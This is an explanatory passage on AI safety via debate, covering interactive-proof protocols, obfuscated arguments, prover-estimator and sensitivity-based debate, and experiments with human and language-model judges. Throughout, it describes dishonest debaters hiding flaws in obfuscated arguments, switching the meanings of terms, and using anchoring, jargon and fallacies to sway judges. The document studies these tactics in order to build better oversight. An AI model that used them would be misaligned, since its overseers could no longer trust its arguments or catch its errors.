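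Rewinding does not help the judge find the one bad passage either, so Guan and colleagues also need the computation to be robust. Like Chen and colleagues' prover, theirs replaces the oracle's answers with bits. It then encodes them and the value of every gate in an error-correcting code. The judge tests the encoding and samples some of the answers, rewinding the prover before each read. About 1.8/ε questions to the oracle (180 if ε is 1%) reduce the total error to 1/3, and repetition reduces it further.

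The prover's work is proportional to the size of the computation. The judge first has to process the description of the circuit, but only once for any number of inputs. After that, the judge's time depends almost entirely on the lengths of the input and output and on ε.

### About 76 questions in place of 67 million

Guan and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits. Their oracle was a small image classifier of the kind used as the judge in the 2018 debate experiment. It took six pixels of an image and a proposed digit as input, and output yes if that digit was its top prediction. It classified 59.4% of random six-pixel views correctly. Each test computation queried the oracle on many random views of one image and output the majority answer.

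The number of views ranged from 256 to 2²⁶, about 67 million. At every size, the median number of questions the judge asked the classifier was between 74 and 80, and the probability that the judge would accept a false claim was at most 2⁻⁴⁰.

The number of random questions needed barely changed because it depends on robustness, not size. The median ε stayed between 30% and 32% because roughly that share of the answers would have had to change to reverse the majority. The number rises quickly for less robust computations. The table gives the smallest number of random questions for which the chance of missing every wrong answer is at most 1%, or at most 2⁻⁴¹, the figure the researchers used for this part of the test.

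| Robustness ε | Questions for 1% | Questions for 2⁻⁴¹ |
|---|---|---|
| 31% | 13 | 77 |
| 10% | 44 | 270 |
| 1% | 459 | 2,828 |
| 0.1% | 4,603 | 28,405 |

The judge saved running time only on very large computations. With 256 views, checking the proof took about 7,000 times as long as computing the majority directly. Checking became faster than direct computation at about seven million views, and at 67 million it took 1.9 milliseconds while direct computation took 15.5. At the largest sizes, the prover took about 60 times as long as direct computation. These comparisons understate the benefit for a slow oracle, because the classifier's answers were already in a table and took almost no time to look up. If each answer came from a person, the number of questions would matter far more than anything else.

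The experiment is weak evidence that the method would help in practice. The researchers picked 50 images whose smallest computation was correct and robust to at least 12.5%. They also concede that a judge who wants to know a majority can estimate it without a prover by sampling about as many views. The protocol is useful when a computation processes the answers further or uses them to choose its next questions, but the test computations did neither.

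In a second experiment, on a computation without an oracle, Guan and colleagues replaced the hash in Flock, a fast existing proof system, with rewinding. The prover ran 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast. Part of the gain came from not having to compute and hash the whole proof. The rest came from weaker security settings, which are acceptable here because a prover that the judge questions live gets only one attempt, while a prover that works alone with a hash can retry until it succeeds by chance. The timings don't include the time needed to save and restore the prover. For a large AI model, each restore means copying the model's state, and the judge restores it before every read.

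### Quantum computations

Properties other than robustness can also make a computation with an oracle checkable. Aaronson and colleagues prove that MIP, the class with several separated provers, contains BQP for every classical oracle. BQP is the class of problems a quantum computer can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error.

Aaronson and colleagues start their proof from an exponentially long table of ordinary bits that describes the quantum computer's state after each step. A quantum state gives every string x a number called its amplitude, and the square of the amplitude's size is the probability that a measurement would produce x. They write the table in a form that lets the judge draw a string with this probability and work out its amplitude from a few entries.

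To check a step, the judge draws a string and compares its amplitude after the step with the one the previous state implies. An ordinary step involves at most four earlier amplitudes. A step that queries the oracle only multiplies the amplitude of x by 1 or −1, depending on the oracle's answer to x, so the judge needs just one query. The judge is most likely to draw the strings with the most weight, where a false entry would do the most damage. The oracle needs to answer only ordinary queries, so nobody has to turn it into a polynomial.

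This result is consistent with the argument about the bad passage. A quantum computer needs about √N questions to find a single no among N answers, so it cannot determine whether all 2ⁿ answers are yes in polynomial time either.

The honest provers must answer questions about an exponentially long table, which is more than a quantum computer could be expected to do. Aaronson and colleagues leave open whether less powerful provers would suffice. They also report that later work found an oracle for which some quantum computations have no proof from a single live prover. Together, the two results are the first to separate IP from MIP with an oracle. Guan and colleagues show that every proof with separated provers also works with a single prover if the judge can rewind it, which removes the gap.

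### Is robustness a natural demand on human judgement?

Chen and colleagues think robustness is a natural assumption when the oracle is a person. People make mistakes, so an output does not mean much if changing a few answers would overturn it. They suggest making other tasks robust through redundancy, by rewording a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

This argument conflates two kinds of error. A sensible procedure should tolerate the mistakes people happen to make, which are more or less random. Robustness requires the output to stay the same under every possible set of changes up to the limit, including the set a dishonest prover would choose.

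Having several lawyers read each passage reduces the effect of random mistakes but doesn't stop a prover from deliberately misreporting their answers. Suppose three lawyers read each of the 1,000 passages, and a passage counts as acceptable if at least two of them approve it. One careless lawyer can no longer spoil the result. But a prover who wants to hide a bad passage that all three rejected has to misreport only two of the 3,000 answers. To have an even chance of finding at least one of the two, the judge must check about 880 answers, compared with 500 when one lawyer reads each passage. With five lawyers per passage, the number rises to about 1,030, more than the 1,000 answers the judge would need to ask one lawyer about every passage.

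Many important judgements have this form. Guan and colleagues describe training a model to read hundreds of pages of a company's records and decide which laws the company has broken. A single e-mail may prove that it broke a law, but a finding that rests on one e-mail is not robust, no matter how many people read the e-mail.

Other judgements depend on many answers together, such as whether most readers find an essay clear. These are robust, but often simple enough for the judge to estimate by sampling. The single-prover protocols are most useful in between, for long procedures whose output depends on many answers but not heavily on any few of them. Nobody has yet shown how common such procedures are. Chen and colleagues leave the question of which realistic tasks are robust to future experiments.

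The judge also needs a written description of the whole procedure, including which questions to ask and how to combine the answers. Chen and colleagues leave open how to check a task that people do not know how to do. In Irving and colleagues' debate game, by contrast, the debaters can choose how to break up the question as they go.

The protocols also assume that the honest prover knows every answer the oracle would give. An AI system would have to predict a lawyer's answers. If its predictions were right 99% of the time, it would pass all 76 random checks with probability only 47%, so a judge who rejects after one wrong answer would reject an honest prover more often than not. A judge could tolerate a few wrong answers, but would then need more questions to tell an honest prover from a dishonest one.

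The judge can check the weaker claim that fewer than 1% of the passages are bad without a prover. If it asks about 459 random passages and none is bad, the claim holds with 99% confidence. That may be enough for one training label among millions, but not for a contract that a single bad passage can ruin. There the judge has to either read about half the contract for an even chance of finding the passage or rely on an opponent who knows where it is.

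## When the debaters cannot find every flaw

An opponent can point to the one bad passage in a contract only if they know where it is. The theorem that debate reaches PSPACE assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so they can always find such a flaw. Real debaters have limited computing power, so a dishonest one can choose an argument whose flaw neither side can find.

### A factor that neither debater can find

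Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), describe tests of debate with human debaters and judges. They fixed several weaknesses in the rules, but a dishonest debater could still often produce what researchers call an obfuscated argument, which contains a fatal error that is very hard to locate.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a number that is the product of two large secret primes. A computer can quickly show that such a number is composite, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. For example, if 91 were prime, 2⁹⁰ would leave remainder 1 when divided by 91. It leaves 64, so 91 is composite, and we learn this without finding its factors, 7 and 13. The Miller–Rabin test refines this idea and is fast even for 400-digit numbers.

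Suppose the secret product has 400 digits and Alice claims it is prime. A composite number has a divisor no larger than its square root, so she splits the candidates up to about 10²⁰⁰ into halves and says neither contains a divisor. Bob has run the Miller–Rabin test and is sure that one of them does, but he cannot tell which. He guesses one, Alice splits it in turn, and after about 664 splits the judge tests a single candidate. The chance that Bob guessed right every time is about 1 in 10²⁰⁰.

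If an argument has N steps and neither debater can tell which one is wrong, a random challenge finds the error with probability 1/N. A judge who accepts every argument Bob cannot refute will therefore accept composite numbers as prime. Rejecting these arguments doesn't solve the problem, because Alice would write the same argument if the number were prime and Bob would still find no error, so the judge would reject real primes too.

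For this question, Bob could show the judge the Miller–Rabin calculation, because mathematicians have proved that the test is right. But a language model may base an answer only on patterns in its training data, with no such calculation to show. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that obfuscated arguments arose naturally in the earlier tests, and suspect debaters will tend towards them in some settings.

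### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* was the first of three attempts to make debate work for debaters with limited computing power. Its definition requires the honest debater to win with probability above 1/2 while running in polynomial time, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited time. In this sense, a protocol that meets the definition makes it easier to tell the truth than to lie. The judge must do much less work than either debater and ideally asks the oracle only a constant number of questions. The name "doubly-efficient" refers to the limits on the honest debater and the judge.

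Cross-examination meets the definition. Alice writes out all T steps of an agreed computation, including the answers she expects a human expert to give. Bob can find a wrong step by running the same computation himself, which takes about T log T operations no matter how long Alice spent preparing her lie. The judge asks the expert at most one question.

This rules out the obfuscated argument about primes, because Alice could not assert "no number in this half divides x" as a single step. She would have to write out some 10²⁰⁰ divisions. The Miller–Rabin test is short enough for her to write out, but it would show that her claim is false.

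Alice may also propose the method herself. If a researcher asks whether caffeine improves learning in college students, Alice can write a plan for answering the question, justify each part, and then carry it out in full view. Bob can object to the plan, the justification or any later step.

During training, Alice and Bob predict what people would say, and people only have to answer the judge's questions. After training, the developers keep running the debates but no longer ask people anything. They trust Alice's output unless Bob objects.

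The drawback is that someone must be able to write down the whole argument in steps that a person could check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that, for a large piece of software, Alice would have to document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. An AI system may reach its answer through much shorter reasoning that people cannot follow, and a version they can follow may be too long to write. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* leaves this case open.

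### When experts disagree

People often disagree about matters of judgement, such as whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. The same paper therefore includes a protocol in which each question has a probability of yes instead of a fixed answer. At each step:

1. Alice states the probability that an expert would say yes, such as 3/4.
2. Alice and Bob each choose a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's choice. They add the two numbers and drop the whole part.
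3. If the result is at most 3/4, the computation continues with "yes", and otherwise with "no". Neither debater can control the outcome as long as the other chooses at random.
4. Bob may stop the debate and object to Alice's probability. The judge then collects many independent opinions and compares the share of yes answers with her figure.

If Bob never objects, the final step of the computation decides the verdict.

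Small errors could still add up over many steps, so the protocol assumes a limit K on how sensitive the computation is to them. If the probability of each answer shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final output must shift by less than K points.

The number of opinions the judge needs is r = 192 · d² · ln 100, where d is 150K rounded up. The paper describes this number as constant when K is constant, because it does not grow with the length of the computation. For K = 1, d is 150, so

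r = 192 × 22,500 × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million.

The number is so large because the judge must detect errors of about a sixth of a percentage point in Alice's probability. Even then, the theorem guarantees only that the judge accepts a true claim with probability at least 3/5 and a false one with probability at most 2/5. A more reliable verdict requires several debates, each of which may need another 20 million opinions.

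Using Hoeffding's inequality, a sharper standard bound, in the proof would reduce the figure to about 3.3 million for the same margins of error. A computer-checkable version of the proof, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, uses different constants, and the paper advises readers to trust those if in doubt. But millions of opinions are far too many to collect about one step of an argument.

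Delicate computations require far more opinions. Suppose an expert approves each of 1,000 passages in a contract with probability 99.99%. The probability that all of them pass is then 90.5%. If the probability for each passage falls to 99.98%, the probability that all of them pass falls to 81.9%. A change of a hundredth of a percentage point per passage therefore changes the overall probability by more than eight points, so K is above 860, and the formula requires more than 14 trillion opinions. According to the paper, the protocol saves work only when K grows more slowly than the square root of the number of steps.

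### Doubt as a defence

Prover-estimator debate, the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, does not require a written-out computation, and Bob no longer has to find the flaw. He only has to say how likely each part of Alice's argument is to be true. If Alice thinks he is wrong, she must say where and in which direction:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes.
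2. Alice says whether Bob's figure is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob assigns a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities settles which subclaims count as true for scoring. Alice gains points if the conclusion that follows from them differs from Bob's previous figure in the direction she named, and loses points if it differs in the other direction.
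5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate continues from step 2 with Bob's probability for it.
6. At the lowest level, the judge's answer replaces the random draw.

The game is zero-sum, and the stakes rise by a fixed factor ρ at each level.

Suppose Alice claims that the secret product is prime. She splits the possible divisors into ten ranges and makes one subclaim about each, with no further levels. Bob says that the number is certainly composite and that exactly one of her ten subclaims is false. He thinks each is equally likely to be the false one, so he gives each a 90% chance of being true. His figures are consistent because a single false subclaim makes her main claim false.

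Alice must now challenge one of the 90% figures. If she picks a subclaim at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 points nine times in ten and loses 0.9 points the other time. Her average gain is zero, and saying "too high" does no better. She could gain points on average only if she knew something about the location of the factor that Bob's figures leave out. Bob therefore wins the argument without locating the flaw.

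### Why delicate arguments lose even when they are true

A dishonest Bob can use the same doubt against a true claim. If the number is prime, all ten subclaims are true, but Bob can still call it composite and give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Alice then picks any subclaim, says 90% is too low, and is certain to gain 0.1 points.

Whether this punishes Bob enough depends on ρ. With one level of subclaims, an honest Bob would have lost 1/ρ² points to Alice at the start for agreeing with her correct answer. If the organisers chose ρ = 2, Bob loses 0.25 points by being honest but only 0.1 by lying, so he lies. If they chose ρ = 10, he loses 0.01 points by being honest, so he no longer gains by lying.

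The right value of ρ depends on how fragile the argument is. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε, errors that affect each subclaim with probability at most ε change the conclusion with probability at most ρε. The errors may be correlated in any way. The argument "All ten subclaims are true" has ρ = 10, because one error in a randomly chosen subclaim affects each subclaim with probability 1/10 but always changes the conclusion.

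An earlier preprint from 2025 got this definition wrong by limiting the conditional probabilities of the subclaims. The corrected version limits the probability of an error in each subclaim taken separately. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the mistake, repaired the theorem and joined the paper as authors.

Only an honest prover needs a stable argument. If Alice's argument is true but unstable, Bob can defeat it, and the debate fails to support a true claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, because the protocol cannot distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. Alice needs only one stable argument, and losing with unstable ones gives her a reason to look for it.

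### A good estimator exists, but finding one is another matter

The theorem guarantees that in a debate with d levels, an honest Alice who can answer every subclaim and has a stable argument earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ points on average, whatever Bob does. It also guarantees that for every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob who limits her average to about 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the share of questions she answers correctly, so wrong answers lower the average she can earn against him.

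The second half matters for obfuscation because this Bob needs only somewhat more computing power than Alice. He may run copies of her, so he can use whatever she knows. The proof starts with a Bob who treats all combinations of answers as equally likely. If Alice can tell his probabilities from the truth, the proof adjusts them to remove that difference, and repeats this until she has no useful test left. The number of adjustments does not depend on how hard the subclaims are.

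But each adjustment uses the true answers, which may take exponential time to compute. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists without giving a practical way to build him, so developers would have to hope that training finds him. One of UK AISI's open problems is to prove that the exponential time is unavoidable, or to find natural assumptions under which it isn't needed.

Bob's size also grows in proportion to q · 2³𐞥, among other factors, where q is the number of subclaims in each step. With ten subclaims, 2³𐞥 is about a billion, and with 99 it is about 10⁸⁹. The protocol therefore works only if each step of the argument has a small, fixed number of subclaims.

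The guarantee is also weaker than in earlier versions of debate. It applies to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then chooses the best reply. Alice commits first, because the proof constructs Bob's strategy based on hers. To imitate this in training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

The theorem also applies only to averages over many questions, so an individual debate can reward a wrong answer. Its conditions are demanding. With ρ = 4 and three levels, it guarantees that Alice is right on more than 95% of questions if she can answer every subclaim on all but one in 25,600 questions and her arguments are stable equally often.

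UK AISI also notes that someone who answers a complicated question usually begins by saying what the question means, and a mistake there can ruin the rest of the argument, however much evidence it contains. The theorems assume that everyone knows which steps are this fragile, which is unrealistic for debates in ordinary language.

### Measuring how easily a conclusion flips

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, proposed a simpler protocol for the same class of arguments. Bob looks only at how the conclusion depends on the subclaims and no longer estimates how likely each one is.

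1. Alice splits her claim into q subclaims and says which of them are true. Under a rule that everyone has agreed in advance, her answers must lead to the claim, or she loses.
2. Bob measures how easily the conclusion would flip if some of her answers were wrong. If the measure exceeds an agreed limit ρ, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that come from the same measurement, and Alice defends her answer to it in the same way.
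4. After d levels, the judge answers the remaining question directly. Alice wins if her answer matches.

The measure is fractional block sensitivity, which theorists already used to study how many places in its input an algorithm must read. A set of subclaims is a sensitive block if changing Alice's answers to all of them flips the conclusion. Bob gives each subclaim a weight of zero or more so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest possible sum of all the weights.

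Bob can pick a subclaim at random, with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all her wrong answers would flip it, so those answers form a sensitive block and by definition have a combined weight of at least 1. If the weights of all the subclaims sum to ρ, Bob therefore picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ.

Li and colleagues explain this with a vote among published papers. Suppose everyone agrees that a thesis is true if most of the 99 papers on it are correct and support it, and Alice says that 66 of them do. If the thesis is false, at most 49 papers are correct and support it, so at least 17 of Alice's 66 claimed supporters are false. Bob gives each claimed supporter a weight of 1/17, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. A claimed supporter picked at random is false with probability at least 17/66, or about 26%. If Alice claims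 only 50 supporters, a single false one is enough to overturn the majority, and Bob may have to check all 50.

| Claimed supporters out of 99 | False ones needed to flip the vote | Fractional block sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 |
| 60 | 11 | 5.5 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 |
| 80 | 31 | 2.6 |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 |

Sensitivity depends on the rule as much as on the evidence. If the thesis needed support from all 99 papers, the sensitivity in the last row would be 99 instead of 2.

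Unequal weights are sometimes best. Take the formula φ = (x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z), and suppose that x, y and z stand for three questions to an expert. Alice claims that φ is false because all three answers are yes. If φ is in fact true, the real answers are 101 or 010, so she is wrong either about y alone or about both x and z. If Bob gives x and y weight 1 each and z weight 0, he catches a false claim with probability at least 1/2. If he picked one of the three questions at random, he would catch a lie about y with probability only 1/3.

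### Three levels of argument

Bob has to pick a wrong answer at every level to catch a lie, so the chance of catching one shrinks with each level. For a false claim, this chance is at least 1/ρᵈ. Suppose each claim about a paper rests on 99 subclaims, and each of those on 99 more, so the full argument ends in 99³ questions for the judge.

| Each claim depends on | ρ | ρ³ |
|---|---|---|
| A majority, with 66 of 99 claimed | about 4 | 64 |
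| A majority, with 50 of 99 claimed | 50 | 125,000 |
| All 99 subclaims | 99 | 970,299 |

In the first case, one debate catches a false claim with probability at least 1/64, and 293 debates catch it with probability 99%. The judge answers one question per debate, so it answers 293 questions instead of 970,299. In the last case, the judge gains nothing from random challenges and would do better to go through every question once.

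Li and colleagues prove stronger guarantees than those for prover-estimator debate. Their guarantees hold for each question, not only on average. Honesty is also a dominant strategy for both debaters, so neither has to adapt to the other. An honest Alice with a suitable argument always wins, and the same sampling strategy for Bob works against every dishonest Alice.

The protocol is demanding for an honest Alice, however. She must find an argument that stays below the limit at every level and answer every subclaim in it correctly. If she predicts the judge's final answer correctly 99% of the time, she has only about a 5% chance of winning all 293 debates, so the judge would again have to tolerate some mistakes and hold more debates.

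Bob, by contrast, needs no knowledge of the subject and no skill at finding flaws, so it seems a program under the judge's control could play his part, at least for rules as simple as a majority vote. The protocol would then need only one untrusted party. For more complicated rules, the calculation could be hard, since 99 subclaims have 2⁹⁹ possible blocks.

This brings the protocol close to the single-prover methods for robust computations. According to Li and colleagues, an ε-robust computation has a fractional block sensitivity of at most about 1/ε. Robustness weights every answer equally, whereas fractional block sensitivity allows the weights that best suit the argument. But neither framework includes the other. Chen and colleagues start from a computation written down in advance, while Alice can break up her claim as the debate goes on.

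### No protocol can do much better with a black box

Li and colleagues also prove that ρᵈ is close to the best possible cost. They treat Bob and the judge as a single checker who sees the whole tree of subclaims, may talk to Alice as much as they like, and can put m questions to the expert in any order. Every question at the bottom of the tree is different, and every step of the argument has fractional block sensitivity at least ρ. To give the right verdict with error probability at most e, the checker needs

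m ≥ (1 − 2e)ρᵈ.

For an error of 1%, this means at least 63 questions when ρ = 4 and d = 3, compared with 950,894 when ρ = 99.

The proof generalises the argument about the one bad passage in a contract by replacing the passage with a sensitive block. A checker who asks few questions will probably miss at least one sensitive block entirely, and so will give the same verdict even if the answers in that block change and flip the correct conclusion.

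The bound counts Bob's questions as well as the judge's, so it is consistent with cross-examination, in which the judge asks only one question even about an argument that depends on every part. Bob must still work out the expert's answer to every question before he can point to a wrong one. The bound therefore applies to the total work of the honest side, and a capable Bob can still save the expert's time by predicting her answers himself.

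The bound also depends on treating the expert as a black box. Li and colleagues note that interactive proofs become much stronger once a prover can work with the code of the computation, as in IP = PSPACE. They think it implausible that anyone could read human judgement as code, but they don't rule out some weaker assumption about it. They also suggest that a better protocol might exploit the limits on Alice's computing power, or Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

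### Where the spread of errors comes from

Fractional block sensitivity has a close counterpart in probabilistically checkable proofs. This comparison is an inference from the two sets of theorems, not a result that Li and colleagues prove.

A PCP's encoding guarantees that a false claim fails a constant share of the judge's possible checks, even if the claim depends on a thousand conditions. Gap amplification, for example, does this by rewriting the claim, which must be an explicit formula.

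Nobody can rewrite an expert's opinion in this way, so the judge can check an argument that rests on such opinions by sampling only if a false conclusion would require errors in a large share of the supporting subclaims, measured by Bob's weights. The quantity 1/ρ corresponds to the constant share in a PCP. A vote of 66 to 33 has this property, but a vote of 50 to 49 barely does. The comparison is weaker for arguments with many levels, because the chance of catching an error shrinks with each level, while in a PCP it stays constant however long the claim is.

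Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider whether a formal proof checker such as Lean could handle mathematical arguments, in which one false step can invalidate the whole argument, while debate handles conclusions that rest on many pieces of imprecise evidence. They present this as an optimistic hope, and some important questions fit neither group, such as whether a single e-mail proves that a company broke the law.

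The remaining option is to make such arguments more stable by adding evidence. In the theory of computation, error-correcting methods can make a fragile computation reliable, and UK AISI asks whether anyone can prove similar theorems for arguments in ordinary language. The extra evidence would have to be independent, which is hard to establish. If all 66 supporting papers rely on the same faulty data set, and nobody can see the fault by reading any one of them, an expert may approve every paper that Bob picks. The fractional block sensitivity is still about 4, because it measures how the conclusion depends on the papers, not whether a majority of papers is a good guide to the truth. The protocol takes the majority rule as given, so the judge has to be right about it before the debate begins.

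## What happens with human and language-model judges

The theorems about debate put a fixed procedure in the judge's place. To apply them to a person or a language model, we have to assume four more things:

- The judge answers the last small question correctly.
- The judge uses the same rule in every debate.
- The wording of an argument does not change the verdict.
- Each term keeps one meaning throughout the debate.

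Experiments have turned up problems with all four, and the trouble with meaning appeared early, in debates between people.

### Debates about an iceberg

In the second half of 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI had people debate physics questions in front of judges who found the subject confusing. *Writeup* describes how they took questions from the book *Thinking Physics*, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate.

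Free-form debates did not work reliably, even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or asked new ones to change the subject. The team therefore made the debaters choose one disputed claim, argue only about it, and then move to a smaller claim within it, much as in the debate about counting primes.

Under these tighter rules, dishonest debaters could still exploit ambiguity. One of them argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases, and so the water spills over. "The iceberg" can mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air inside it. The ice alone does displace more water once the air has gone, but the water would spill over only if the total displacement increased, which it doesn't. The dishonest debater used whichever reading suited the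 part of the argument under attack.

The judge couldn't simply rule against anyone who was ambiguous. Each argument had a limit of 250 characters, so honest debaters were ambiguous too.

The same trick works with numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are five primes up to 10, three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. There are only four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. If Bob challenges her first count, she lists 2, 3 and 5, and if he challenges the second, she lists 5 and 7, counting 5 again.

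### Questioning a copy of the opponent

To stop this, Barnes and colleagues let Bob question a copy of Alice from earlier in the debate and quote its answer to the judge. Bob might ask a copy from just after she gave her two counts whether each range includes 5. The copy doesn't know which count he will attack. If it puts 5 in only one range, the count for the other range is wrong. If it puts 5 in both, the counts are right but include 5 twice, so they don't support a total of five. If several copies give different answers, Bob can show the judge the contradiction.

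Barnes and colleagues call this cross-examination. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the same word for a different method, in which Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob points to a wrong step. When Bob questions a copy, nobody has to write out the computation.

This is why the formal version of the game reaches NEXP, the class that two separated provers also reach. An ordinary debate can halve a run of 2³⁰⁰ steps only if a full description of the machine's state at one moment fits into the debate. If the machine's memory is exponentially large, Alice can describe only part of it, and she can fill in the rest to suit herself after Bob has chosen a half.

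A copy of Alice from the start of the debate can report any bit of the memory at any step. The copy cannot know which half Bob will dispute later, so its answers amount to a fixed table, which is far too long to write down but can be queried at any entry. The model assumes that each debater knows everything the other knows, so Bob can predict the copy's answers. He steers the debate to a single step where the table is wrong, and the judge reads only the few bits involved. If Alice now gives different bits, Bob quotes the copy's answers to show the contradiction. The table can include an exponentially long certificate, which extends the method to problems in NEXP.

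Copying an AI model is easy, but human debaters need a substitute. Barnes and colleagues suggest two:

- A debater who is surprised by an answer can take the debate back to the earlier round. The opponent then settles the meaning, and play continues from there.
- Each debater has a partner outside the room. If Bob suspects that Alice has changed her meaning, her partner answers the same question after seeing only the earlier part of the debate. Bob wins if his own partner can tell which answer came from hers.

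The team had not tested the version with partners. They found questioning copies promising in several practical examples, but this is much weaker evidence than reaching their target of a 90% success rate would have been. They still had no answer to obfuscated arguments.

### No help, one advocate or two opponents

Later experiments mostly compare three conditions, which roughly match the formal models.

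| Help for the judge | Usual name | Formal counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| None | Direct judgement | P |
| One advocate | Consultancy | NP, or IP if the judge asks questions |
| Two opponents | Debate | PSPACE |

In a 2018 experiment with handwritten digits, Irving and colleagues tested a classifier as the judge, both alone and with two opposing debaters. In the six-pixel version, its accuracy rose from 59.4% alone to 88.9% when each debater had named a digit in advance. Some of this gain may come from the rules, because the judge chose among all ten digits when alone but only between the two named digits in the debate. When the debaters did not name digits in advance and the judge still chose among all ten, its accuracy was 74.4%.

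Researchers then turned to debates in ordinary language, often about long stories that the judge could not read. Carro, Mester and colleagues summarise the results in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). Short debates tested in 2022 did not make judges more accurate. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the debaters had access to a text hidden from the judge. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges in the same setting, and that more persuasive debaters helped them more. Kenton and colleagues (2024) included tasks with no hidden text, on which judges who heard a debate were not consistently more accurate than judges who answered alone.

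Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the advantage of debate shrinks when the judge can read the passage being debated. Part of debate's early success therefore probably came from debaters showing judges evidence that the judges could not otherwise see.

The comparison with a single advocate also depends on the experimental setup. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that experimenters in these studies told the consultant to argue for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always believed the consultant would therefore score exactly 50%. This is a reasonable test of soundness, which has to hold against dishonest provers, but it is less informative about a consultant who can choose which answer to defend.

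### People who read debates between AI models

Carro and colleagues tested 507 people on questions about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements in three turns each, with up to 100 words per turn. Each person chose a statement, read one debate and chose again. About half started with a false general belief about the topic.

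Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, a statistically significant gain. With a single advocate, who could be assigned either statement, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate result is encouraging but modest. The debate group started below 50%, so guessing the second time would have raised its score to about 50%, and 57.6% is not far above that. A significant gain in one group and none in the other also doesn't prove that the two methods differ.

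People who read a debate and then answered a question about a related subtopic were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance.

Irving and colleagues suggested majority votes as a remedy for fallible judges. When Carro's team combined individual judgements into votes, groups were right 62.5% of the time after a debate, or 65.3% if confident people's votes counted for more. But individual judgements pooled from the debate and deliberation experiments were right 61.3% of the time, so voting added little. Letting the judges discuss the debate with each other made almost no difference.

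Confidence was more useful. When people rated their confidence at 85 out of 100 or higher, their judgements were right 75% of the time. Only 27.6% of judgements were that confident, so a trainer who used only those would have to discard most of the feedback.

### Does wording sway the verdict?

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this directly with 369 people. The participants read debates between language models about who was guilty in a detective story. One side argued against the real culprit and the other against an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches in one of four ways:

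- repeating an early claim so that it would anchor the reader's judgement,
- adding logical fallacies,
- using professional-sounding jargon, or
- making the speeches longer.

These changes moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. Each technique alone had an estimated effect of 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none of these effects was statistically significant, because far fewer people saw each technique.

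The experiment may overstate the problem for debate. The researchers left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out a fallacy or translate the jargon. They also kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six language models and pushed none the other way. The longer speeches contained an extra supporting reason, so they differed in more than wording. But the researchers wrote these techniques into prompts by hand, and a debater that trains against a judge could find better ones.

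Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even a correct verdict does not determine what else a transcript conveys to the judge.

### Language models as judges

Carro and colleagues also gave their debates to language models. The table shows accuracy before and after a debate for models that had no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Before | After | Significant change? |
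|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Most of the models answered a large majority of the questions correctly before the debate, so there were fewer errors for it to correct. All but the smallest were still far more accurate than people afterwards, so the table does not show that people are better judges. It does show that a debate can make a judge worse, because Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, did no better than guessing after one.

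The researchers also instructed models to hold a false general belief about the topic. Claude Sonnet 4 then chose the right statement 13.1% of the time before a debate and 8.1% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. Two judges with similar knowledge can therefore respond to the same arguments quite differently.

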